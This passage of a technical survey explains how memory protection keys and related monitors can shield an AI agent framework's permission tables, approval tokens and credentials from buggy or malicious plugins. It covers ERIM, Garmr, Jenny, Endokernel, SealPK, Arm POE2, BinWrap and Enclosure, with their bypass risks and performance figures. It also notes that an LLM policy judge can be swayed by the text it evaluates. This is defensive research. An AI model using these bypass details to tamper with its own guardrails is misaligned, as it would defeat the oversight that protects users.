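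### Rules that plugins may read and secrets they may not

Protecting guardrail state can mean preventing untrusted code from writing to it (integrity) or from reading it (secrecy). Lefeuvre and colleagues treat integrity as a prerequisite for the other protections, including secrecy. Code that can change a component's data can usually make that component leak its secrets.

Most of the permission table only needs to be protected from writes. A plugin gains little from reading that the assistant may send mail only to company addresses, and a good rule should work even when it is known. *ActPlane* takes this approach in the Linux kernel. A privileged process loads the rules before the agent starts, and the design's guarantees depend on the agent being unable to write to them.

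| Guardrail state | Needs integrity | Needs secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on tools and arguments | Yes | Usually not |
| Call counters | Yes | No |
| Record of who approved what | Yes | If it contains personal or confidential details |
| Approval tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Passwords and signing keys | Yes | Yes |

An approval token is a value that serves as proof of the user's consent to a call. Any code that can read the token can present it, so the token, like a password, needs protection from reads as well as writes. *ThreadLock* (Blair, Robertson and Egele, 2023) aims to prevent harms such as an ordinary user obtaining an administrator's security token from another thread of the same program. It uses protection keys to control which threads may access such data, and it slowed the Apache web server, the Redis data store and the MySQL database by at most 1.06 percent. Blair and colleagues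 assume an attacker who can read or corrupt data but cannot run their own code, which excludes the author of a malicious native plugin.

ERIM has an integrity-only variant for data that untrusted code may see. The only difference is the closing value, which blocks writes but allows reads. In the example, it would be 0x55555558 instead of 0x55555554. The framework could then read the permission table directly when it tells the model which tools are available, and would enter the gate only to make permission decisions or change the table.

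The permission decision should stay in the trusted component even when untrusted code can read the table. A check that ran as untrusted code would read the correct rules, but the PDF library could overwrite its local variables and its result. The readable variant exists to reduce gate crossings in programs that read protected data constantly, and an agent framework has little need for that.

A framework with both kinds of state could use two keys, for example key 1 for the rules and key 2 for the tokens and passwords. The closing value would still be 0x55555558, because it already blocks all access to key 2, and the opening value would become 0x55555540. Gülmez and colleagues' rollback library is similar. By default, its isolated regions can read the main program's data but not change it, and developers also block reading where the data includes cryptographic keys.

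It is harder for the trusted component to keep a password secret than to prevent changes to the rules, because it must protect every copy of the password but only one copy of the rules. The password may have entered the process through a settings file and passed through ordinary memory first. To log in to the mail server, the assistant must also run encryption and network code that can read the password, so all of that code has to be trusted.

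A narrower operation, signing requests, avoids some of this growth. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes that a security kernel hold an agent's credentials and never expose them to the agent's application code. The agent asks for a signature, and the kernel returns it without releasing the key. The paper argues that an agent that stores its own credentials loses its identity along with its memory when someone compromises it. A trusted component inside the process could offer the same operation for services that accept signed requests, but it would still have to handle the password for a mail server that requires one.

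### What the tests measured

Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues tested ERIM on three kinds of program, chosen because they cross the boundary very often. They ran the tests on 16-core Intel Xeon servers.

In the first test, the trusted component contained an NGINX web server's encryption routines and its session keys, which encrypt the traffic with individual visitors. The server ran on one core and repeatedly sent the same file to 300 simulated clients. Throughput fell most with 1 KB files, by 4.8 percent from about 87,000 requests a second. At that file size, the server crossed the boundary about 1.2 million times a second, or 14 times per request. With files of 64 KB and more, the loss disappeared, but only because the network had become the bottleneck and the core had time to spare.

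The 4.8 percent loss is for a single core. With three cores, the loss reached 5.5 percent at one file size, but the spread between runs makes the difference hard to interpret. The loss did not trend upward through ten cores, which is expected because each core has its own key register. In a more realistic run that served 15,520 Wikipedia pages according to their popularity, throughput fell by 2.7 percent.

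The second test is the closest to an agent framework. It used the integrity-only variant to sandbox the SQLite database library, an untrusted native plugin loaded by the trusted JavaScript runtime, Node.js. Node.js ran on a protected stack and switched to an ordinary one before each call into SQLite. The separation took 437 lines of added code, including a second copy of a basic memory function, which was needed because the shared version relied on constants in protected memory.

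SQLite's own benchmark ran 4.3 percent slower on average. The slowdown stayed below 6.7 percent in every test with fewer than a million switches a second, and the worst was 15.4 percent, at about 8.2 million switches a second. An agent framework would make far fewer than a million switches a second.

The third test covered code-pointer integrity, a defence that stores a program's jump addresses in a separate region and checks every write to it. The original version only hides the region at a random address. ERIM regards this as no protection at all and instead puts a gate around each write. Across a standard set of benchmarks, the gated version ran 5.3 percent slower on average than unprotected programs, compared with 4.7 percent for the original.

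| Test | Trusted component | Switches per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGINX, one file, one core | Session keys and encryption | 0.6 to 1.3 million | 0 to 4.8% |
| NGINX, Wikipedia pages | Session keys and encryption | 0.6 million | 2.7% |
| Node.js with SQLite | The JavaScript runtime | Up to 11.2 million | 4.3% on average, 15.4% at worst |
| Code-pointer integrity | Code that writes the pointers | Up to 89 million | 5.3% on average |

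One program, a network simulator, did much worse than the average in the last row. It made 89 million switches a second and took 144 percent longer to run than with the original defence. It updated pointers one at a time in tight loops, and each update went through the gate. Moving the gate outside the loops would have removed most of the switches, but nobody had implemented that. An agent's policy check can avoid the same problem by passing a complete tool call through the gate at once instead of one argument at a time.

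All these tests measure speed. The argument for ERIM's security instead relies on the two invariants, and it holds only if its assumptions are true.

### What the trusted component has to get right

Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues assume nothing about the untrusted component, which may contain any bug and may be controlled by an attacker. They assume that the trusted component has no exploitable memory errors, does not disclose protected data, and never calls untrusted code while the protected memory is open. They also assume that the list of its entry points is correct and that the kernel and processor work as specified. Leaks through side effects such as timing are out of scope.

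It is reasonable to expect a small policy check to have no exploitable errors. Comparing a recipient with a list of allowed addresses takes perhaps a few dozen lines. ERIM's library, including its gates, start-up code and code inspection, has 569 lines. A full policy engine is harder to keep free of such errors, because every library it calls while the table is open is also part of the trusted component. These may include a parser for policy files, a text-matching library, a logger and a database. A memory error in any of them can change the send-mail row as easily as an error in the PDF library could without a key.

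Databases give some idea of how common such errors are. Meignan--Masson and colleagues used a language model to classify ten years of bug reports and security advisories for seven database systems, and it attributed 7.8 percent of them to memory safety. The share was 9.2 percent for DuckDB, a database that programs often embed in their own process. They present these figures as rough estimates, and most of the errors caused crashes. Even so, a policy engine that stored its rules in an embedded database would have trouble meeting ERIM's assumption. Writing the engine in a memory-safe language would help with its own code but not with the native libraries it uses.

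Complicated work is better kept outside the gate. In *ActPlane*, the compiler that turns readable rules into a form the kernel can enforce is not part of the trusted code. The rules that carry guarantees are in place before the agent starts, so a compiler bug during the agent's run can weaken only the rules the agent has added for itself. A framework could likewise parse its policy files before loading any plugin, leaving only a simple lookup behind the gate. Li and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, as evidence that a real guard of this kind can be small enough to verify.

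They also identify a problem that memory protection doesn't solve. If the policy check uses another language model to judge an action, that model reads the action's text, so whoever wrote the text can influence the verdict.

Extension hooks can break the first invariant. For example, if the policy engine lets a plugin supply its own logging function and calls that function during a check, plugin code runs with the permission table open. The engine has to finish the check and close the table before it calls the logger.

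The security of the permission table depends heavily on the list of entry points. In ERIM, programmers mark the functions that may serve as entry points, usually with a special sequence of characters in their names, and ERIM accepts the resulting list as it is. If someone marks an internal function that changes a row without checking who requested the change, any plugin can call that function through a valid gate.

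Even when the list is correct, any caller can use the listed functions at any time and in any order. The mail assistant's "edit this row" function serves an administrator's settings page, which runs in the untrusted component. Requests from the page and from the PDF plugin arrive through the same gate with the same rights. The function therefore needs evidence that the plugin cannot produce, such as the administrator's digital signature on the change. Alternatively, it can refuse all edits once plugins have loaded.

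Tests of existing software suggest that developers often miss such problems. Lefeuvre and colleagues wrote a tool that sends malformed data across the boundary between two parts of a program, and tried it on 39 boundaries in 25 applications. It found 629 flaws, and only three boundaries had none. The developers had mostly not designed these boundaries to withstand malicious code on the other side, so the count reflects what happens when someone splits finished software into isolated parts.

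One of the boundaries was the interface to OpenSSL's session keys, the same kind of boundary that ERIM's NGINX test used. The memory isolation worked, but the interface could not keep the keys secret because it accepted their locations from the caller. The proposed fix is for the trusted side to keep its own record of where the valid keys are. A policy check should work the same way, with the caller naming a tool and the trusted component finding that tool's row in the permission table.

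Plugin interfaces were among the worst in the study, because they tend to give plugins direct access to the host program's internal data for speed and flexibility. Apache passes each of its modules a request structure with more than 75 fields, many of which lead to further structures. When the tool tested the text-formatting library inside one Apache module instead of the whole module, it found 5.5 times fewer crashes. This is a reason to isolate only the native PDF library rather than the entire plugin, if the rest of the plugin is trustworthy.

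Four years later, Hu, Sun and Olivier still describe these flaws as rampant in *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (2026), and note that most research on isolation does not address them. They are trying to use language models to write the missing checks, with early results on a single sample flaw. For now, whoever designs the interface has to write them. The number of flaws in an interface was related to the complexity of the data crossing it, but not to the number of functions. A policy check that takes a tool's name and a few plain values and returns yes or no is therefore much easier to defend than one that accepts the framework's whole session object.

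## Keeping untrusted code from changing its own access rights

A call gate protects the permission table only if no other code in the process can open the table. On x86, any native code can open it by writing to the key register. Therefore, protection keys on their own stop accidents, such as a stray write from the PDF library, but not attacker-controlled native code. The first version of Arm's Permission Overlay Extension has the same weakness.

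In *Safe in the sandbox*, Corry and Gupta describe how Cloudflare uses memory protection keys in production as an extra barrier between customers' JavaScript programs. Their threat model covers an attacker who can corrupt data in memory, but not one who can run arbitrary machine code, because that attacker "could disable memory protection keys".

A framework that loads native plugins must defend against the attacker that Cloudflare's engineers leave out. Published systems also inspect code before it runs, prevent any page from being writable and executable at the same time, filter system calls, and control signal handling. The trusted code that enforces these rules is usually called a monitor. Researchers found gaps in the early designs, mostly at the kernel interface, and later systems fixed many of them.

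### Inspecting code before it runs

Inspecting machine code before it runs ensures that the code can open the protected pages only through the call gate. ERIM (Vahldiek-Oberwagner et al.) scans each page of code for WRPKRU and XRSTOR before the processor may execute it. XRSTOR reloads saved processor state, which can include the key register.

A WRPKRU is safe if it matches one of the two in the call gate, where the next instructions either take the thread straight to a listed entry point or check that the protected pages are closed. An XRSTOR is safe if the next instructions end the program whenever the option to reload the key register was on. ERIM doesn't make a page executable if the page contains an unsafe copy of either instruction.

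The scan is fast, taking 3.5 to 6.2 microseconds per page on 18 benchmark programs and 17.7 milliseconds in total on the largest, which has 3,918 pages. A PDF library with 2 MB of machine code has 512 pages, so the framework's one-time scan of it would take 2 or 3 milliseconds. ERIM can also delay scanning each page until a thread first tries to run code there, which saves time when a program uses only a small part of a large library.

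Harmless programs can fail the inspection because the scan also has to count byte sequences for WRPKRU or XRSTOR that occur by chance. Instructions on x86 vary in length and can start at any byte, so these sequences sometimes appear inside a longer instruction or across two neighbouring ones. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues searched 204,370 binaries from five Linux distributions and found 1,213 occurrences of the two sequences in code.

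They wrote a tool that replaces the affected code with equivalent code that lacks the sequence. If the sequence spans two instructions, for example, the tool inserts a do-nothing instruction between them. The tool rewrote all 1,023 occurrences that a standard disassembler could interpret. The researchers didn't know which inputs would make the original programs reach the rewritten code, so they tested the method on two small programs of their own.

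Rewriting was not enough for newer software. In *GARMR*, Voulimeneas, Mechelinck and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiments on a more recent Linux system. The rewriting tool could not remove every unsafe instruction from the standard C library, the maths library and the program loader, so ERIM blocked the affected pages from running and even trivial programs stopped early.

The Garmr system still uses the rewriting tool, but it also places hardware breakpoints on the instructions that the tool misses. A hardware breakpoint is a debugging feature that interrupts a thread when it reaches a chosen instruction. If a thread reaches an unsafe WRPKRU, Garmr ends the program. It allows an XRSTOR that would leave the key register unchanged.

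A processor has only a few breakpoints, and each thread has its own set. So once a program has several threads, Garmr makes any remaining page with an unsafe instruction non-executable and emulates the harmless instructions on it. Emulating each instruction is slow, but few pages need it. An agent framework would need a fallback like this because it receives its plugins already compiled and can't ask every author to rebuild them.

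### Separating writable and executable pages

An inspection result is valid only while the code stays the same. The monitor must therefore ensure that no page is writable and executable at the same time. ERIM assumes that the kernel enforces this rule, but Linux by default allows pages with both permissions.

Garmr enforces the rule itself by checking the system calls that map memory or change its permissions. It first makes a page neither writable nor executable, then scans it, and makes it executable only if it passes. During a scan, other threads must wait to make any system call that could change the pages being scanned.

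Programs normally load a library by asking the kernel to map the library's file into memory, so a later change to the file could change the loaded code. Garmr instead copies the file's contents into private memory, then scans and runs the copy. It also does not allow executable memory that several processes could share.

*Jenny*, by Schrammel, Weiser and colleagues, has a stricter rule of refusing to load code from any file the user can modify. Many agents install plugins in the user's directories, where the user can modify every file, so Garmr's copying would suit them better.

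This separation slows loading or generating code, but not ordinary execution. On an unmodified Linux kernel, ERIM uses a second process to approve each request for executable memory, which makes those system calls about ten times slower. Adding around 100 lines of code to the kernel avoids most of that delay.

The delay matters more for programs that generate machine code as they run, as JavaScript engines do. ERIM's design supports an engine that writes new code to a non-executable page and then requests execute permission for it. ERIM scans the page when a thread first runs it. If the engine has produced an unsafe sequence by chance, the program crashes, so the engine's developers would need to build the rewriting rules into its compiler. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues had not implemented this support when they published their tests. Garmr's rules also exclude some older engines, which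 map the same memory once for writing and again for execution.

### Filtering system calls

By default, the kernel lets any code in a process change a page's permissions or key. Some system calls also access memory without checking the key register. A system call filter must ensure that only the trusted component can change the permissions or keys of protected pages, and that the kernel never accesses those pages on behalf of untrusted code.

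Garmr stops untrusted code from allocating keys, freeing them or attaching them to pages. It also blocks use of the debugging interface and installation of further system-call filters. Many programs need calls such as those that map memory, so Garmr checks the arguments of these calls and refuses any request that would affect protected pages. It identifies the caller by reading the key register. If the register shows that the protected pages are open, the trusted component must be running.

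A separate monitor process makes most of these decisions, and switching to it takes time. Garmr therefore sends it only calls that programs make rarely. Programs open files too often for that, so a 79-line kernel patch compares each file with a short list of sensitive ones and allows the rest.

Voulimeneas and colleagues measured the slowdown for web servers. The last row of the table below also includes the Redis data store. A shadow stack is a protected copy of the addresses that functions return to.

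| Protected data | Mean slowdown from isolation alone | Mean slowdown with Garmr |
|---|---|---|
| Code pointers | 3.87% | 4.10% |
| Shadow stack | 0.71% | 1.43% |
| OpenSSL session keys | Not reported | 0.47% |

In a few configurations the protected server was slightly faster than the unprotected one, so differences of about a percentage point may be noise. Garmr's larger drawback is the amount of code that must be trusted. The framework has 9,536 lines, plus about 1,000 to adapt it to the two isolation systems in the study. That is many times the size of ERIM's library, and errors in much of the code could undo the isolation.

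Jenny instead decides inside the process whether to allow a system call. A 319-line kernel module reads the key register at each system call the monitor has selected for checking. If the register shows that the monitor made the call, the module lets it through. Otherwise, the module sends the thread to the monitor, which examines a private copy of the arguments. If the monitor approves the call, it makes the call for the plugin, using the plugin's access rights.

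The setup in Jenny's test with the NGINX web server resembles an agent framework with two plugins. The monitor blocked all system calls from a compression library and limited a password-checking module to files in its own directory. With both restrictions in place, the server was 5 percent slower on requests for empty files, where filtering should be most noticeable. Schrammel and colleagues contrast this with an earlier filter, based on the debugging interface, that cut NGINX's throughput by 60 percent.

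That test used 14 of the 16 protection keys. The monitor took two, the three parts of the server took one each, and the nine threads each took one for their private copies of arguments. A framework with more threads would have to share keys among threads or protect those copies another way.

Yang, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Endokernel*, used a more systematic method to choose which system calls to restrict. Earlier researchers had mostly read system call descriptions and judged which calls looked dangerous. Yang and colleagues searched the kernel's source code for internal functions that access memory without checking keys, then traced which system calls led to them. Some cases still needed manual analysis, so the method makes omissions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

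Endokernel's monitor allows harmless system calls and checks the arguments and results of riskier ones. It carries out some calls itself in place of the kernel and blocks the rest, including calls to io_uring, an interface whose background work might not follow the calling thread's protection-key rules.

The monitor also has to keep its records correct when several threads make calls at once. When a call changes a page's permissions, the monitor and the kernel can't update their records at the same time. Endokernel therefore records the lower of the old and new permissions until the call finishes. The monitor may briefly reject a legitimate request from another thread, but it won't grant access based on an outdated record.

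New processes need the same protection, because a child process begins with a copy of its parent's memory, including the permission table. *The Endokernel* (Im, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which describes an earlier version of the design, requires every child process to contain the same monitor. It also keeps the restrictions in place when a process replaces its program with another. This matters for agents because their tools often start other programs.

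In the 2024 tests, Endokernel's faster configurations added 0.5 to 2 microseconds to each system call. Network programs slowed by 1.5 to 5 percent and compute-heavy benchmarks by less than 4 percent. Programs that work mainly with files slowed by 4 to 55 percent, and slowed most when they made many small reads and writes. If the PDF converter made 1,000 system calls per document, the monitor would add at most about 2 milliseconds, far less than the time the model takes to respond.

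Some software may not run under these restrictions. Yang and colleagues ran 1,926 compatibility tests that had passed on the unmodified kernel, and 95.95 percent also passed under Endokernel. Of the 78 failures, 19 came from deliberate security restrictions, such as the ban on debugging. Others arose because Linux can't change the key on some kinds of shared memory. Endokernel also blocks unrecognised system calls, so its developers have to review new kernel features before plugins can use them.

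### Handling signals

When a signal interrupts a thread, the kernel saves the thread's registers in memory, including the key register, and reloads them after the signal handler finishes. The monitor must stop untrusted code from altering the saved values and stop a plugin's handler from running in the middle of a policy check. Garmr's prototype doesn't protect signals, so a framework that used it would need another system to do so.

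Jenny installs its own handler for every signal and passes each signal to the component that registered for it. The kernel saves the registers on a separate stack protected by the monitor's key. Linux normally starts a signal handler with access only to memory with key 0, so Schrammel and colleagues added 33 lines to the kernel to let it use the protected stack. Plugin handlers don't receive the saved registers, which might contain secrets from the trusted component.

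If a timer signal arrives while the policy check is increasing the count of sent messages, Jenny delays the signal until the monitor has finished and is about to return to untrusted code. This prevents a deadlock in which the handler waits for a lock that the interrupted code still holds. In one benchmark, sending and catching a signal under Jenny took 1.22 times as long as usual.

Endokernel goes further and emulates the whole signal system, including registration, blocking, delivery and return. It queues signals and delivers each one when the thread is about to resume the component that should receive it. Yang and colleagues argue that if the kernel and the monitor each manage part of signal handling, their records of a signal's state can differ, and that full emulation avoids this. They still needed a small kernel patch to fix a crash that could occur when signals arrived while protection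 keys were in use.

Emulation requires more trusted code, but it gives the monitor one consistent record of which component a thread was running and which rights the thread should have afterwards. A framework could reduce the need for either approach by preventing plugins from installing signal handlers, if the plugins' libraries can work without them.

### Sealable keys on RISC-V

Much of this software exists because the processor is designed to let any code write the key register. *Efficient Sealable Protection Keys for RISC-V* (Delshadtehrani, Canakci and colleagues, 2020) changes the processor instead, which is easier for researchers to do with RISC-V because its instruction set is open. The resulting design, SealPK, provides 1,024 keys and lets a program permanently restrict how they can change.

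| What the program seals | Effect | Use in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The protected region | Its pages keep their key and ordinary permissions | The permission table stays protected |
| The set of pages | No more pages can join the region | A plugin can't place the framework's other data behind the table's key |
| The access rule | Only code in one range of addresses can change the rule | Only the call gate can open the table |

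The kernel enforces the first two seals when a program asks to change a page, and the processor enforces the seal on the access rule. Before carrying out a register write, the processor compares the instruction's address with the permitted range and raises a fault if the address is outside it. A process can set each key's range only once. A plugin that contains the instruction, deliberately or by chance, therefore cannot use it on the sealed key.

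This removes the main reason to scan plugins, but some software checks would still be necessary. The seal restricts where the register write can be, but doesn't control how a thread reaches it, so the call gate would need to confirm that the table is closed before returning to untrusted code. Schrammel and colleagues also point out that SealPK doesn't address system call security.

Delshadtehrani and colleagues built the processor on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and ran it at 25 MHz with a complete Linux system. Using SealPK to protect a shadow stack caused a mean slowdown of 21.00 percent on the SPECint2000 benchmarks, 14.81 percent on SPECint2006 and 8.52 percent on MiBench. A shadow stack changes its access rights at every function call, so these figures are a poor guide to the slowdown for an agent that makes a few policy checks per tool call.

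The tests used the seals on the region and its set of pages. According to the paper, the shadow stack could also use the access-rule seal, so the slowdowns may not include that seal's effect. The complete design used 65.83 percent of the FPGA's lookup tables (its basic logic units), compared with 60.21 percent for the unmodified processor, a relative increase of about 9 percent.

### Arm's second Permission Overlay Extension

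Arm announced a second version of its Permission Overlay Extension in 2023. It keeps the access rules in tables that the kernel manages, not in a register that a thread can change. *Complets* (Sartakov, 2026) explains how ordinary programs could use this version.

The processor checks each memory access using the key of the page that contains the running code, the key of the page being accessed, the type of access, and a new number called the thread index, which identifies the thread's current state. The same instruction can therefore succeed in the policy check's code and fail in the PDF library's code, even on the same thread.

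The mail assistant could use a trampoline, a short piece of trusted code that moves a thread between components, much like a call gate.

| Running code | Key of the code's pages | Thread index | Access to the permission table |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF library | 2 | 2 | Read only |
| Trampoline | 1 | 1 | None |
| Policy check | 3 | 3 | Read and write |

A request from the PDF library to the policy check would take four steps:

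1. The thread jumps from the library to the trampoline. Its index is still 2, which gives it almost no rights there except to change its index or go back.
2. The trampoline changes the index to 1 and saves the library's registers in memory that the library can't change.
3. The trampoline changes the index to 3 and jumps to a fixed entry point in the policy check.
4. The thread can now write to the permission table, because both its location and its index match the policy check.

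The kernel's tables determine which index changes are possible from each state, so the library can't give itself the policy check's rights by writing a register. Hardware checks replace the search for unsafe register writes.

The processor does not, however, force a thread to enter another component at a fixed address. Code can jump to any instruction on any executable page that its current thread index allows. The trampoline controls entry points instead. In Sartakov's prototype, it has fewer than 100 instructions and stores no data of its own, so it should be much easier to verify than a large monitor. The model also doesn't prevent a component from making system calls, so a framework would still need to filter them.

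The prototype ran on Arm's functional model, a program that imitates a processor's behaviour but not its speed, so Sartakov has no measurements from a real processor. A one-way move between components took about 75 instructions, and Linux support needed roughly 300 new lines of code. How long those instructions take will depend on how chip designers store and retrieve the new tables. Sartakov warns that timings from the first version of the extension would be a poor guide to the second.

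### What each kind of plugin requires

A protected page and a call gate provide most of the benefit against a buggy plugin. The PDF library is very unlikely to accidentally run a register write with a value that grants access to the permission table. A framework might still scan the library, since that takes only milliseconds, but it wouldn't need a full monitor just to catch accidental register writes.

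A framework needs all four defences against a compromised plugin that contains native code, because the attacker can influence which instructions run and which system calls the process makes. Restricting the plugin's system calls also limits what the attacker can do next. Yang and colleagues isolated the command-line parser in `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. They gave the parser access only to the command line and an output buffer, which prevented a known attack from gaining administrator rights. This took about 200 lines of changes. A PDF converter is also a parser, and a framework could give it access only to the document and a buffer for the text.

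Containing a malicious native plugin requires the same defences, but researchers disagree about whether protection keys are suitable for this. Schrammel and colleagues include a malicious plugin in Jenny's threat model, and the 2024 version of Endokernel assumes that an attacker fully controls one component. Im and colleagues instead assumed in 2021 that the application was buggy but benign. Sartakov considers the first generation of keys suitable only for containing software faults.

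The more cautious position seems right for a framework that accepts native plugins from strangers. Jenny and Endokernel show that a monitor can run at a reasonable speed, but each extended the list of kernel features that a monitor must control. Neither proves that the list is complete, and a new kernel version can add to it. These systems make an attack harder and are worth using for libraries from known developers, but they give less reason to trust code whose author may be hostile.

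A framework can't safely use only the defences with the lowest overhead, because the defences depend on one another. Inspection works only if code pages stay unchanged, which requires control over system calls. Garmr and Jenny use the key register to identify which code made a system call, and that works only if inspection has prevented improper register writes. Signals can interrupt any of these steps. The monitor and every defence therefore have to be active before any plugin starts.

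Any framework that lets plugins load native libraries or generate machine code at run time needs this full set of defences, even if most of its plugins do neither. The defences do not restrict a plugin's direct access to files or the network unless the monitor has separate rules for it.

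## Plugins in Python and JavaScript

Many agent plugins are written entirely in Python or JavaScript and run in the same interpreter as the framework. They are harder to contain with protection keys than native libraries are, even though a plain script can't write to the key register. Keys can separate two pieces of code only if each keeps its data on its own pages and the thread changes its access rights when it moves between them, and an ordinary Python or Node.js program does neither.

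### One heap and one interpreter

Suppose the office assistant is a Python program and the PDF converter is a plugin written entirely in Python. The permission table is then a Python dictionary on the heap, the area of memory for objects that a program creates as it runs. The plugin's objects are on the same heap. CPython, the standard Python interpreter, groups objects by size, not by owner, so a row of the table and one of the plugin's strings can lie a few bytes apart. A protection key applies to a whole page, and a 4 KiB page has room for 64 objects of 64 bytes. Meignan--Masson and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to protect individual objects with keys.

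Moving the table to its own page isn't enough, because the interpreter performs every write. When the administrator's settings page assigns a new value to the send-mail row, the interpreter finds the row and runs a machine instruction that stores the value. It runs the same instruction, with the same value in the key register, when the plugin assigns a value to that row. The processor therefore can't distinguish the permitted write from the forbidden one, because only the interpreter has the information about which script contained the assignment.

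JavaScript has the same problem. V8, the engine inside Chrome and Node.js, compiles frequently used scripts to machine code, but the plugin's compiled code and the framework's still share one heap and have the same rights to it.

In CPython, the program would soon crash if the framework closed the table's page before running plugin code and reopened it afterwards. Each object contains a count of the references to it, which the interpreter updates whenever a reference is added or removed, so even reading the table writes to its page. CPython's garbage collector, which frees unused objects, also stores some of its records inside objects and can run while a plugin is running.

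A framework could instead keep the table in native memory behind a call gate and let Python code request decisions from it. This would protect the rows from ordinary assignments. But the framework code that requests a decision and acts on the answer would still consist of Python objects on the shared heap. A plugin that changed those objects could prevent the policy check from running.

### Native libraries called from a script

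The boundary is clearer when a script calls a native library, as Python programs can do through the standard ctypes module. *Unsafe Impedance* (2024) points out that such a library shares the interpreter's memory, but banning native libraries would exclude much of the software people use for machine learning in Python. However, each call passes from the interpreter to the library at a known point, where the thread can give up its access to the interpreter's heap. The library can keep its own data on separate pages.

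Christou, Ntousakis and colleagues (2023) built BinWrap, which does this for native add-ons in Node.js. They first measured how common such add-ons are in NPM, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Of 1,508,366 packages, 63,381 (4.2 percent) depended directly or indirectly on one of the two native-code interfaces they studied. More than three quarters of those had a single native dependency.

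A call to a native function under BinWrap works as follows:

1. The main thread passes the call to a separate thread that runs only this add-on, and waits for the result.
2. The add-on's thread has no access to the pages that V8 manages, which carry their own protection key.
3. If the add-on needs V8, for example to create a JavaScript string, it calls one of V8's interface functions. BinWrap's version of the function opens V8's pages on entry and closes them before it returns. The thread also wipes the part of the stack that the function used.
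4. A filter limits the thread to the system calls that the add-on and the interface functions need, according to an automatic analysis of their code.

The separate thread is necessary because the Linux filter applies to individual threads, and a thread can't loosen its filter later. This design lets BinWrap run on an unmodified kernel, whereas Garmr, Jenny and Endokernel all needed additions to the kernel.

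BinWrap also checks each add-on for instructions that could change the key register. Christou and colleagues found no accidental ones in the 500 most popular native modules. The trusted code does contain such instructions, so BinWrap hides that code's location. The add-on calls the trusted code through short functions on pages that it can execute but not read. This is stronger than relying on random addresses alone, because the add-on can't read the addresses from those functions. The protection fails if the addresses leak another way.

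Christou and colleagues tested their system by reproducing attacks on four known flaws in native libraries. The protection keys stopped one library from reading outside its own memory and another from writing outside its own. Keys alone would not have stopped the other two attacks, in which the system call filter prevented the compromised library from starting another program.

Typical programs slowed by 0.71 to 10.4 percent in tests on Node.js 8.9.4, which was already several years old. Most of the overhead on the native side came from coordinating the two threads, and changing the key register took negligible time. In a test that only added 1 to a number, passing each addition to another thread took 240 times as long as doing it directly, or 80 times as long when the threads checked continuously for work instead of sleeping. A converter that an agent calls once per document would not be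 slowed this much.

BinWrap would suit an agent framework with a buggy PDF library, but its threat model excludes add-ons whose authors try to evade it. It also relies on the interface functions, which run with full access to V8's memory. A framework would have to keep references to its permission table from the add-on, which could otherwise use one of those functions to change the table.

Most native add-ons come with some JavaScript that wraps the native functions. BinWrap is built around protection keys, but it restricts this wrapper code with software checks. It analyses the code to work out which objects the wrapper needs, then checks accesses to JavaScript objects against that list at run time.

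### Separate heaps for packages and modules

Ghosn, Kogias and colleagues, in *Enclosure* (2021), tried to extend hardware protection to the scripts themselves. An enclosure is an addition to a programming language that restricts what a function can access while it runs. By default, the function can use only the packages it depends on and can't make system calls. Developers can grant more permissions, such as read-only access to another package's data. The restrictions also apply to everything the function calls, including code in packages the developer has never looked at.

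The first version is for Go, a compiled language. A modified compiler and runtime give each package its own pages for code, global variables and heap objects. Packages that have the same access rights in every enclosure share a protection key, so programs usually need fewer than 16. A thread writes a new value to the key register when it enters an enclosure and restores the old value when it leaves. The system also scans the program for other writes to the key register and filters system calls.

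Calling an empty function took 86 nanoseconds with an enclosure and 45 without one. Ghosn and colleagues also tested three small applications in which an enclosure contained nearly all the third-party code.

| Application | Without an enclosure | With an enclosure and keys | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting an image | 13.25 ms | 14.88 ms | 12% |
| Go's standard web server | 16,991 requests per second | 16,738 | 2% |
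| The FastHTTP web server | 22,867 requests per second | 22,025 | 4% |

The image program slowed the most because it repeatedly needed new memory. Each time the runtime moves memory to a package's heap, it makes a system call to change the pages' key, which took about a microsecond for four pages. The program's enclosure contained 166,000 lines of library code, and the application itself had 32 lines.

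The Python version is a prototype based on CPython 3.9.1. Ghosn and colleagues changed 600 lines so that each module, Python's equivalent of a package, has its own memory allocator and its own pages. The interpreter has only the plugin's restricted rights while it runs plugin code. If the plugin assigns to an object in a module that it may only read, the interpreter tries to write to a page closed to writes, which causes a fault. The key register's value therefore depends on which script is running, a distinction that an ordinary interpreter lacks.

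Reference counting made this version slow. When code in an enclosure reads an object that it isn't allowed to change, the interpreter still has to update the object's reference count, so the prototype switches to full access, updates the count and switches back. In one test, the plotting library matplotlib drew a chart from read-only data. The program made nearly a million switches and took about 18 times as long as in standard Python.

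Ghosn and colleagues measured that figure using Intel's virtualisation feature, VT-x, which their system can use instead of protection keys. Based on their other measurements, a switch takes roughly 440 nanoseconds with VT-x and 20 with keys, so a million switches would take about 0.44 seconds with VT-x and 0.02 seconds with keys. A version with keys should therefore be much faster, but they didn't time one.

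In a second test, also with VT-x, the data was writable, so the interpreter could update the reference counts without switching. The program then took about 1.4 times as long as in standard Python, mostly because of a one-time setup. The test was meant to show how an interpreter might perform if it stored reference counts away from the objects. The same approach wouldn't suit a permission table, which needs protection from writes above all. Until someone separates the counts from the data, a Python framework has to choose between frequent switches and an unprotected table.

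Programmers would also have to change how they write code. Python creates most objects implicitly, so the prototype adds a function that copies an object into a chosen module's memory. The enclosure lets a plugin use any module it loads while running, unless the developer has ruled this out.

Ghosn and colleagues recreated several malicious packages that attackers had published for Go and Python. The default restrictions and limited system calls stopped most of the attacks without breaking the packages' legitimate functions.

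### A heap and a key for each customer

Cloudflare Workers, the main production example, runs customers' JavaScript on Cloudflare's servers without a shared heap. A single machine hosts thousands of these programs, so Cloudflare puts many in each process and gives each program an isolate, a separate instance of the V8 engine with its own heap. A script in one isolate has no references to objects in another, so its ordinary assignments can't reach them. V8 provides this first boundary entirely in software.

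A bug in V8 could let a script escape its isolate. In September 2025, Corry and Gupta described how Cloudflare added a second layer of protection by modifying V8 to put a protection key on each isolate's heap. V8 already uses a few of the 15 non-default keys, partly to stop threads from modifying the compiled code they run, which leaves about 12 for isolates.

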